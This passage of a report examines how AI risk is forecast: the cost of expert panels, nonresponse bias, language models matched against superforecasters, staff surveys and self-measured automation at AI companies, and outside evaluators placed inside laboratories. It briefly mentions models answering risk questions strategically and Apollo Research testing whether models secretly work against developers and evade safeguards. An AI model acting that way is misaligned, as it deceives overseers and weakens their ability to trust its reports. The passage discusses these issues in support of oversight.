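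| ForecastBench human baseline, 2024 | 39 superforecasters | 9 days | 20 assigned questions, with more if they wished |
| Delphi on AI risks, 2025 | 272 experts | September to November | Three rounds on up to 24 risks |

If "dozens of hours" means 30, the tournament took about 5,000 hours of participants' time, or two and a half years of full-time work. Prices are harder to find. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based partly on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, puts the price of hiring a team of superforecasters at "thousands of dollars" and the time needed at several weeks, but gives no breakdown.

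An organiser can make a rough estimate of her own. Assume that a model of one AI risk needs 40 quantities, that she wants ten experts to estimate each one, and that each estimate takes 15 minutes:

40 × 10 × 15 minutes = 6,000 minutes = **100 expert-hours**

At an assumed fee of $200 an hour, 100 hours of expert time costs $20,000. That figure excludes the time the organiser spends writing the questions and recruiting the panel, and the time experts spend reading the background material and learning to state probabilities. If she adds a second round in which experts spend five minutes reconsidering each answer, she needs another 33 hours of their time.

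The 40 quantities may also depend on each other. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so an expert who is wrong about one may be wrong about both. Jackson and colleagues note that five quantities have 10 possible pairs and ten have 45. The 40 quantities here have 780 pairs. If the organiser asked her ten experts about every pair, at 15 minutes each, she would need 1,950 more hours of their time. Most people who build such models assume that the quantities are independent, even though this is rarely justified.

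Karger and colleagues made a similar compromise. Half of the questions that ForecastBench gives to AI systems combine two events, such as whether the stock market will reach a record high and whether the economy will enter a recession. They left these questions out of the superforecasters' set because expert forecasters are expensive, so they had no direct measure of how well people forecast combinations of events.

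Experts' answers also go out of date. Workshop participants generally thought organisers should revise a risk model when the evidence changes substantially, for example after a new kind of attack or the release of a much more capable AI system. If that happened four times a year, the 100 hours would become 400, and the organiser would probably have to keep asking the same ten people.

Even publishing the results can take long enough for AI to advance substantially. Saeri and colleagues finished their last round in November 2025 and published in June 2026. If METR's time horizons doubled every four months, they would have more than tripled in those seven months.

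### How scarcity turns into bias

Having few experts would matter less if participants were a random sample of eligible experts. But experts choose whether to answer, and their reasons may be related to their views.

Suppose an organiser writes to 1,000 AI researchers to ask how likely AI is to cause a certain disaster. A fifth of them are very worried about it and keen to reply.

| | Worried | Not worried |
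|---|---|---|
| Researchers contacted | 200 | 800 |
| Estimate each would give | 20% | 2% |
| Share who reply | 40% | 10% |
| Replies | 80 | 80 |

The average of the 160 replies is 11%, almost twice the 5.6% it would have been if everyone had replied. The median is even more misleading, since it is also 11% but would have been 2%. If the organiser wrote to 10,000 researchers instead, 1,600 would reply and their average would still be 11%.

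Long exercises can increase the bias as people drop out. If half of the unworried researchers leave before the final round, but only a fifth of the worried ones do, the average rises from 11% to 13% without anyone changing their mind.

Dropout rates in real exercises are high enough to matter. About half of the experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament dropped out, as did about a fifth of those in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study. If those who left held much the same views as those who stayed, the exercise lost only some precision. Organisers can check this by comparing the two groups' first-round answers.

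She can't do this for people who never replied, but she could phone a random sample of them and ask a single question. In the example above, 120 of the 840 researchers who did not reply are worried. If she reached 50 of the 840 and all of them answered, she would expect about seven worried people and an average of 4.6%. Weighting that figure at 84% and the original replies at 16% brings the estimate back to 5.6%, so 50 short calls would improve her survey more than 9,000 extra emails would.

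Nonresponse can also make estimates of risk too low, for instance if the most worried researchers work for companies that forbid them to answer. An organiser therefore can't correct for it by lowering every estimate.

### Fewer experts, or superforecasters with a briefing

An organiser short of experts might simply use fewer of them, and the loss is smaller than it sounds. Suppose every expert's error has the same typical size, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is r. The average of n experts then has a typical error of

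√(r + (1 − r)/n)

times that of a single expert. If r is 0.3, the figure is 0.61 for ten experts and 0.66 for five. Halving the panel makes the error 9% larger and saves 50 of the 100 hours. Doubling it to 20 would cost another 100 hours and make the error only 5% smaller, because extra experts do not remove the mistakes that they all share.

ForecastBench's human baseline suggests that choosing forecasters well can matter more than having many. Each question had an average of 49 answers from members of the public and eight from superforecasters. The public's median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.121 and the superforecasters' 0.096, where lower is better. Members of the public had an hour to answer 20 questions, while the superforecasters had far more time and could discuss the questions with each other, so skill doesn't explain the whole difference.

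A small panel is fragile, however. If one of five experts misunderstands a question or withdraws, a fifth of the evidence is wrong or missing. Five people are also less likely to cover every subject. Even among Saeri and colleagues' 272 experts, only 34 felt able to give probabilities for the least familiar risk.

Another option is to have experts explain the relevant facts and causes to superforecasters, who then use them to estimate probabilities. Each group would do what it does best. In the illustration, two experts could spend ten hours each writing a briefing and answering questions, which would cut the expert time from 100 hours to 20.

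Superforecasters' records partly support this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters did about as well overall as domain experts, though worse on AI. Workshop participants doubted that they would do as well on highly technical questions, such as how much an AI system helps with one step of a cyberattack. A briefing might give them the knowledge they need, but it would also pass on any mistake the two experts made. A dozen superforecasters could then repeat that mistake in forecasts that seemed independent.

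### How well language models forecast

Language models are the cheapest substitute for scarce experts. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) estimates that a model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take its author, a forecaster, a week. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, which may bias his estimate, but the difference in speed is not in much doubt. Models are only useful substitutes, though, if their forecasts are accurate.

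ForecastBench tests this by giving AI systems 1,000 questions every two weeks. It uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. The questions come from prediction markets, forecasting sites and regularly updated data, such as the number of protests in Niger each month.

In 2024 superforecasters were clearly ahead. Their score of 0.096 compared with 0.122 for the best model, which had seen the crowd's own forecasts for the market questions. The best model without them scored 0.136. By October 2025 the superforecasters' lead had become modest, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

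In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

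The claim of parity means that the institute found no statistically significant difference. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance 41% of the time. The figure was 14 to 16% for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, so the evidence that they have caught up is weaker.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so to compare the two, the institute has to estimate how well the superforecasters would have done on those questions. The institute accepts that this comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

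Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", when discussion is essential to their method. This seems overstated, since Karger and colleagues report that about halfway through the nine days, the superforecasters could see each other's forecasts and reasons and discuss every question. They did have much less time to update their forecasts than in their ordinary work.

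A more serious objection is that models may be copying market prices. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding by the institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. ForecastBench's original scoring could reward this, because it compared forecasts on unsettled market questions with the crowd's latest forecast. Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but, by its own explanation, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Copying a market is a sensible way to forecast interest rates, but most of the quantities in an AI risk model have no market price. A system that had relied on copying would have to forecast them without one, which it had not shown it could do.

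Later contests used up-to-date human forecasts. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, a comparison of people and AI systems, and projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that in September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. *Tetlock Among the Machines* cautions that results in such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

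FutureEval's summer 2026 contest was closer to a strict test. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points a question. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The summer gap was so small compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935) that either team could be the better one. Individual professionals still took the top four places.

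On short-term questions with clear answers, an organiser can now expect a good AI system to forecast about as well as a team of skilled people, at much lower cost. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's contests as evidence that professionals led AI systems "by a large margin". That was true in mid-2025, but the contests' spring and summer results no longer support it.

### Language models as stand-ins for experts on AI

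Models may be less accurate on questions about AI risk than on those in the contests, partly because many risk questions are conditional, such as how likely attackers are to get into a control system if they attack the grid. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts the blog's writer spoke to in 2026 expected models to improve gradually but thought they were still behind the best superforecasters.

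Like people, models also seem to have trouble forecasting AI. According to the same post, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year (the Millennium Problems are a famous set of hard mathematics problems). Some experts see these errors as one large mistake about AI progress since 2022, not as proof of a lasting bias. Either way, replacing experts with models would not obviously correct the errors.

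A model's forecasts for 2050 are also as hard to check as an expert's.

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, has tried using language models in place of cyber security experts. Malcolm Murray, one of the workshop paper's authors, helped to develop the method, which Jackson and colleagues describe. The team chooses an attack scenario and, starting from historical data where it can, estimates how often such attacks happen, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage results. Human experts, or language models standing in for them, then estimate how those quantities change when attackers have an AI system that reaches a given score on tests of hacking skill. A computer simulation combines the estimates into a range for yearly damage.

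In a simplified example with invented numbers, 100 groups each attack twice a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success, for a yearly total of $10 million. If AI raises the number of attacks per group to three a year and the success rate to 8%, the total becomes $24 million.

Otter Quarks, who worked on SaferAI's method, and colleagues found that models could give coherent and plausible estimates for this kind of question. Coherent estimates would, for instance, show more damage from a more capable AI system, but they can still be far too high. If a model overestimated each of the four quantities in the example by 50%, its answer would be about five times too large (1.5⁴), but it would still rank a stronger AI system as more dangerous than a weaker one. Jackson and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that such estimates are accurate in absolute terms.

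Agreement with human experts would not be enough to show that a model's risk estimates are reliable. Workshop participants found it promising that some models' estimates correlate strongly with those of experts, but a model that doubled every expert's figure would correlate perfectly with them. Groups of human experts also disagree with each other on these questions, so it is unclear which group a model should match.

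Telling one model to answer as a banker, a hacker and a police officer may not produce real differences of opinion. Jackson and colleagues cite work by Selby and others in which expert roles improved models' answers, though the answers were still biased towards well-documented situations and differed between models. When the writer of Astral Codex Ten asked about telling a model to adopt the view that AI will advance quickly, the institute's experts replied that the model just raises all its estimates about AI without working out what the view implies. Ten answers from one model also draw on the same training data, so they are worth much less than answers from ten independent experts.

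Asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are is also circular. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems might recognise that people were using their answers to assess AI, and answer strategically. Officials may also trust a model less than a human expert, even if the model has the better record.

Models are most useful for questions that nobody would otherwise be asked. They could estimate all 780 pairs in the earlier illustration, which are too many to put to ten experts, and repeat the estimates whenever a new AI system came out. The experts could then spend their 100 hours on the quantities that most affect the result.

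Some of those quantities can be measured. In an uplift study, researchers give novices access to an AI system and see how much better they do at a task, such as a hacking challenge, than novices without it. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results with a risk model's estimates. If an organiser asked both her experts and a language model to predict the result beforehand, she would learn how far to trust each of them on similar steps. Each measurement would also leave her with one fewer quantity to ask the experts about.

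## Forecasts drawn from a single organisation

Gruetzemacher warned that his method would be hard to apply if all the available experts came from one organisation. AI forecasters often face this problem because the people who know most about the newest models work for the few companies that build them. Gruetzemacher also expected those companies to find it easier than universities to get experts to take part. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide whether one of its models could replace junior researchers.

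Colleagues can all be wrong in the same direction because of who their organisation hires and keeps, what they stand to gain, what information they share, or what they are afraid to say. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others.

### Why colleagues make the same mistakes

A company that is trying to build human-level AI mostly attracts people who think it is possible, so its staff probably expect it sooner than other researchers do. Resignations can also shift the average forecast. Suppose five of a company's 20 employees put the chance that AI will cause a certain disaster at 30%, and the other fifteen put it at 2%. The average is 9%. If four of the five resign, it falls to 3.75%. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".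 A later survey of Anthropic's staff would not include him.

Employees' pay and careers also depend on the company's success, which can bias their forecasts in either direction. Sarma and colleagues point out that laboratory researchers have an incentive to emphasise how much AI contributes to their work. But the same researchers have a reason to give a low estimate if a high one would require the company to add expensive safeguards or delay a product. An outsider therefore can't correct for these incentives by moving every forecast date later.

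Colleagues who rely on the same internal tests and hear the same arguments can share a mistake, even if they are honest and have nothing to gain. Outside forecasters may make the same mistake, because much of their evidence comes from the companies. At Jackson and colleagues' workshop, experts worried that developers publicise their successes but not their failures. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Meta, which submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard. That version differed substantially from the one Meta released, so its ranking could have misled anyone who used it to judge the released model.

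Finally, employees may keep quiet about what they believe. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said his former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right, some might hide a worrying forecast even if no colleague had ever been punished for giving one.

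### Why more colleagues don't help much

Doubling a panel of ten experts may only slightly improve the accuracy of its average forecast, because experts share some errors. Colleagues probably share more. If each person's error has variance σ² and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the average of n forecasts has error variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With independent errors, the variance would be σ²/n, so the average forecast of n colleagues is as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. For 16 colleagues with a correlation of 0.5, that is 16/8.5, or about 1.9 people. The table gives the equivalent number of independent people for other values of n and ρ.

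| Correlation between errors | 16 colleagues | 130 colleagues | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 130 | None |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 9.4 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

These correlations are illustrative, as nobody seems to have measured them among employees of an AI company. Measuring them would be hard, because the errors that colleagues share don't show up as disagreement. Suppose 16 colleagues forecast the year AGI will arrive, each with a typical error of 10 years, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Their answers will typically differ from the group's average by about 7 years. An analyst who assumes the errors are independent will divide 7 by √16 and report a margin of error of 1.8 years. The true typical error of the average is 7.3 years, about four times as large.

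The formula also works only if forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. If everyone at the company expects AGI five years too early because the company hired only people who expected it soon, the average will also be five years too early, no matter how many employees are asked.

### The case for asking insiders

Insiders have information that outsiders cannot get. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public, so most outside researchers could not test it on their own work. Sarma and colleagues add that the most informative data on how much AI helps with AI research, such as internal productivity figures and records of code changes, belong to the laboratories. This access is the best argument for a suggestion Gruetzemacher mentioned, that only such insiders may be qualified to forecast advanced AI. He also suggested that a forecaster might deliberately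 use a biased sample to give more weight to the organisations doing the most relevant work.

Suppose access to unreleased models halves each insider's typical error, which cuts the variance to a quarter. By the variance formula, 16 insiders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would then be as accurate as 16 outsiders whose errors have a correlation of 0.075. Outsiders who read the same news and follow the same debates are unlikely to be that independent, so the insiders would probably be the better panel.

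The argument depends on how much access improves a forecast. Access could easily halve a forecaster's error about the next model, which she may already have used, but it is much less likely to halve her error about when AI will transform the economy.

There doesn't seem to be a published record of scored forecasts by laboratory staff and leaders, which would show how much their access helps. Sarma and colleagues report that in early 2026 some laboratory leaders expected AGI within one to four years. Those forecasts can be scored by 2030 if the leaders defined AGI clearly enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, has moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. This shows that he changes his mind when the evidence changes, but not how accurate his forecasts are.

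### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

Anthropic assesses whether each new model could automate research, because that might dangerously speed up AI development. By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, its models had reached the highest level that most of its automated tests could measure, so it relied mainly on its staff survey. It concluded in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low.

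METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined that conclusion. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%.

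Five of the 16 employees initially gave other answers. Anthropic sent them direct messages to clarify what they meant, then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had changed their minds on reflection. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

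Following up only the employees who gave high answers can bias a survey even if nobody pressures them. Suppose three of the five high answers were mistakes, and so were three of the eleven low answers, because those employees had imagined a harder threshold. Anthropic would still have five high answers if it checked everyone, but only two if it checked just the employees who gave high answers. METR saw summaries of the real conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it still thought the follow-ups could have biased the results.

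The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told employees in the survey's title and opening sentence that it would use the survey to rule in or out ASL-4, a level in its safety policy that calls for stricter safeguards. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up AI research without replacing researchers, for instance by doing all the engineering and running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Better wording would not have resolved this objection. Anthropic later described a partly similar situation in *When AI builds itself*, reporting that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still has large gaps in judgement when choosing goals. An employee could truthfully answer that such a model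 can't replace a junior researcher, even if it had made her own research much faster.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. METR's own tests showed the model's limits, and people had used the model for months without any credible reports that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

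The survey was also a missed chance to find out which employees forecast well. The three months are over, and METR's evidence suggests that the model did not become able to replace junior researchers. An employee who had said 40% would have a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.16, and one who had said 1% would have a score of 0.0001. An answer of "<50%" cannot be scored. METR recommended that Anthropic add an option for chances below 1% or let employees enter any percentage. If employees had entered percentages, Anthropic would now have a small set of scored forecasts.

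### What developers believe AI does for them

METR also doubted the survey because of an experiment it had run with software developers. In 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly decided, for each of their tasks, whether they could use AI. Sarma and colleagues report that using AI increased the time tasks took by 19%, though the developers believed it had reduced that time by 20%.

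These developers were judging work they had just done, and they didn't work for an AI company. Their error therefore can't have come from loyalty to an employer or fear of a manager, and anonymous answers would not have corrected it. METR also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result, and they did even worse, expecting AI to cut the time needed by nearly 40%.

The trial used tools from early 2025, so it doesn't show how AI affects programmers now. METR's later data pointed towards a speed-up, but many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult. The trial still gives companies a reason not to use developers' impressions as their main measure of AI progress, since developers may not be able to tell whether AI made them faster or slower.

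Anthropic's staff have since reported a far larger effect. According to gentic.news, Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent thought Claude Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold. Anthropic's system card for the model, a document describing its abilities and risks, also put the productivity gain at about fourfold.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises Anthropic for not explaining what the fourfold figure meant. It might mean that a week's work done with AI would have taken four times as long without it. But some of that work, such as drawing 30 extra charts, may have been worth doing only because AI made it quick. A much stronger claim would be that AI helps the company as much as if all its technical staff did everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. The post's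 guess is that the multiplier in this stronger sense was about 1.55.

His rough model shows how much the difference matters. Faster staff still have to wait for experiments to run, so he assumes that speeding up staff by a factor of s speeds up research by a factor of s^0.55. He attributes two-thirds of AI progress to research and one-third to bigger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. This gives

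speed of AI progress = ⅔ × s^0.55 + ⅓

| Speed-up of staff | Speed of AI progress | Time needed for a normal year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 1.18 times | 10.2 months |
| 4 times | 1.76 times | 6.8 months |
| 5.3 times | 2 times | 6 months |

Anthropic treats a doubling of the speed of progress as a dramatic acceleration. It estimated that achieving this through higher productivity would require a roughly 40-fold gain, about ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research estimates that a 5.3-fold gain would be enough, but its model is uncertain. The model's author considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and a fourfold speed-up of staff would make AI progress 1.3 times as fast with the first and 2.1 times as fast with the second.

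If the author believed the stronger reading of the fourfold figure, he would move his median date for AI that can automate coding from 4 years away to 1.3 years away. He complained that almost no details of the survey were public. He is an informed outsider, yet his forecast could change by nearly three years depending on the wording of a survey question he hadn't seen.

### Companies that measure their own progress

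An organisation can measure its work directly instead of asking employees for their impressions. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the prototype R&D Automation Index that Anthropic published in September 2026. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it does most of the task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

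Anthropic applied the scale to internal records, including Slack messages. It found that Claude worked at AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading", on 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so Claude was in effect grading itself. Suppose the model wrongly rated one in ten lower-level tasks as AL4 and missed one in ten real AL4 tasks. The true share for August would then be 20%, not the reported 26%. But a model with that error rate would also have reported at least 10% in February, when the reported figure was below 1%. A constant tendency to overrate Claude therefore can't explain the rise.

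Some of the change could come from a shift in measurement error between the two months. There may have been more borderline tasks by August, or staff may have started to describe their work differently on Slack. Outsiders could check by rating a random sample of the same records from both months without knowing which month each came from. Campbell (2026) reports Anthropic's view that any laboratory could reproduce the index and that third parties could validate the results, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

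Even an accurate index would measure only how much of the work AI does, and a company can automate a large share of its work without making discoveries much faster. Sarma and colleagues note that automation may be needed just to keep progress at its current pace. They also suggest that planners reconsider long timelines once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. If a government adopted that rule and relied on a company's own index, whether the government acted could depend on how the company counted borderline tasks.

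In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its "automated research intern" milestone, which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. This is consistent with the announcement, since interns need help. But because OpenAI chose the definition, made the measurements and judged the result, the announcement is weak evidence that its forecasts of later milestones will be right. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it could agree now with an outside judge on what would count as reaching it.

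### Outside panels, anonymity and published forecasts

An organiser can reduce shared errors by recruiting from several organisations. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.5 between colleagues and 0.2 between people at different organisations. Here is what the same 16 people would be worth:

| Where the 16 people work | Equivalent number of independent people |
|---|---|
| One organisation | 1.9 |
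| Two organisations, eight from each | 2.6 |
| Four organisations, four from each | 3.3 |
| Sixteen organisations | 4.0 |

On these assumptions, four people from each of four organisations are more useful than any number from one. The gain would be smaller if the organisations resembled each other. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, so panellists from four AI companies in San Francisco might make many of the same mistakes. They recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

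Anonymity helps employees who are afraid to disagree only if they believe nobody can identify them. With a panel of 16, a manager might recognise an employee from her reasons alone. An outside organisation could collect the answers and publish only totals. Redwood Research would like a third party to survey or interview staff in this way at several companies. Larger surveys are possible. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI tools at work.

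The Redwood Research author would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about what "four times more productive" means than from an unbiased sample. Choosing respondents this way would reduce misunderstandings but could increase selection bias, because people who think a lot about AI forecasts may have unusual views about them. An organiser could survey both groups and report their answers separately.

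Experts should disclose their interests, including their employer and any shares they own. Readers could then compare the forecasts of people with and without a stake, but they couldn't tell whether a difference came from the stake or from inside knowledge. Disclosure would therefore give readers a reason to look more closely at a forecast, but no way to correct it.

Published forecasts with percentages and deadlines can reveal all of these problems, because an error affects the score whatever caused it. A laboratory could ask its staff every quarter what its next model will be able to do, publish the median forecast, and later publish the result. Within two years it would have eight sets of scores. It could keep trade secrets out of the questions by asking about performance on public benchmarks.

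### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside experts usually lack the access that an AI company's employees have, but those employees are not independent of the company. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October, giving six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). This was a clear improvement on METR's review of the staff survey, when Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't and removed nothing from the review. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control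 over what outside reviewers could publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. For example, Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. The table compares Apollo's terms at OpenAI with METR's at Anthropic.

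| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and researchers who can explain them |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
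| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

The access and publication terms for METR come partly from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and those for Apollo from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi. He welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise because the evaluators don't get employee-level access. OpenAI presents the agreements as the first phase and as part of its commitments under a White House accord.

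Apollo's rule on conversations would seriously hinder anyone collecting forecasts. Suppose an OpenAI researcher privately tells Apollo that she thinks there is a 40% chance of fully automated AI research within a year. Apollo can't independently establish what she believes, so it could publish her forecast only if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could at least say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would make it easier for worried employees to speak.

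Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, while banks don't choose their regulators. METR states in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access to models and free use of them. An evaluator that needs this access for its work still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Evaluators can also have more limited rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

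A company's own governing bodies could choose reviewers instead. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of the risk reports. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

METR now works inside both companies, which lets it compare them. But if its tests miss some kind of dangerous behaviour, its reports on both companies will probably miss it too. Using several evaluators with different methods, as OpenAI plans to do, reduces that risk. Evaluators may also come to share the staff's assumptions after months in the same offices.

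OpenAI's first assessments cover how its models behave and how well its safeguards work, but not the accuracy of its staff's forecasts or its claim to have built a research intern. METR could begin to fill the gap at Anthropic by rating a sample of the records behind the automation index and privately asking staff for probability forecasts that it could later score.

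## Making decisions when no forecast can be trusted

Outside evaluators may gather better evidence from inside AI companies, but nobody can check a forecast about the 2040s until the 2040s. Governments have to decide long before then how much to spend on testing AI systems or protecting power grids.

Gruetzemacher based his argument for expert judgement partly on Goodwin and Wright's review, but they concluded that every method of forecasting rare events has weaknesses, whether used alone or in combination. They recommended two responses that don't need a good forecast. An organisation can protect itself so that surprises do less harm, or it can deliberately challenge its own thinking so that fewer events surprise it. If they are right, a planner should ask how much her decision depends on a forecast before choosing between statistical and expert forecasts.

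### Protection against surprises

Redundancy, or keeping spare capacity, is one form of protection. A hospital that uses AI to schedule operations could keep enough trained staff to do the scheduling by hand for a week. This costs money every year, but it helps whether the AI system fails, an attacker disables it or the supplier goes bankrupt, so the hospital doesn't need to know which is most likely.

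Goodwin and Wright also suggest checking whether each major option is flexible, diversified and insurable. The hospital could rent its AI system instead of buying it, and use a second supplier whose system works differently. Insurance relies more on forecasting, because the insurer needs a probability to set the premium.

Some governments plan in a similar way. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), Nestor Alfonzo Santamaria of the OECD described how Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden prepare for consequences that many disasters share, such as the loss of electricity or transport. Spain was studying how to redirect its factories in an emergency, so that it would not need a separate stockpile for each kind of emergency. Crews who can restore power after a storm can also restore it after an AI-assisted attack.

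This kind of protection works less well for harms with no ordinary counterpart, such as developers losing control of an AI system. It is no use against human extinction, because nobody would be left to recover.

### Scenario planning

Scenario planning prepares an organisation for several plausible futures without estimating how likely each one is. Goodwin and Wright describe a version called intuitive logics, which works roughly like this:

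1. Participants list the uncertainties that could affect the organisation, along with trends that are already settled, such as how many people will be over 65 in ten years.
2. They group items that influence each other into clusters.
3. They pick the two clusters that are most uncertain and would affect the organisation most.
4. They reduce each cluster to two possible outcomes and combine these to get four scenarios.
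5. Four subgroups each write a story of how the present could lead to one of the scenarios, including how people with something to gain or lose would react.
6. The organisation tests its plans against all four stories.

Suppose a health ministry is deciding whether to train 500 more radiologists. It might build four scenarios by combining two uncertainties, how reliable AI becomes at reading scans and whether the law requires a doctor to check each one. If AI becomes very reliable and the law doesn't require a doctor's check, many of the new radiologists will have little to do. In the other three scenarios, hospitals will still need them. The ministry might decide to train 250 now and reconsider the rest in three years, which would be tolerable in all four scenarios.

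There is little evidence that scenario planning improves results. Goodwin and Wright found only one study of its effect on companies' performance. Just 22 water firms and 25 IT consultancies answered that study's survey, which Goodwin and Wright considered too few to support even tentative conclusions.

Scenarios also tend to reflect participants' existing worries. The European bank that overlooked the approaching subprime crisis had used scenarios, and its directors chose one cluster about ageing customers with interest-only mortgages and another about the future of mortgage brokers. The bank could have invited outsiders with conflicting views, whom practitioners call "remarkable people", though nobody knows whether they would have brought up subprime lending.

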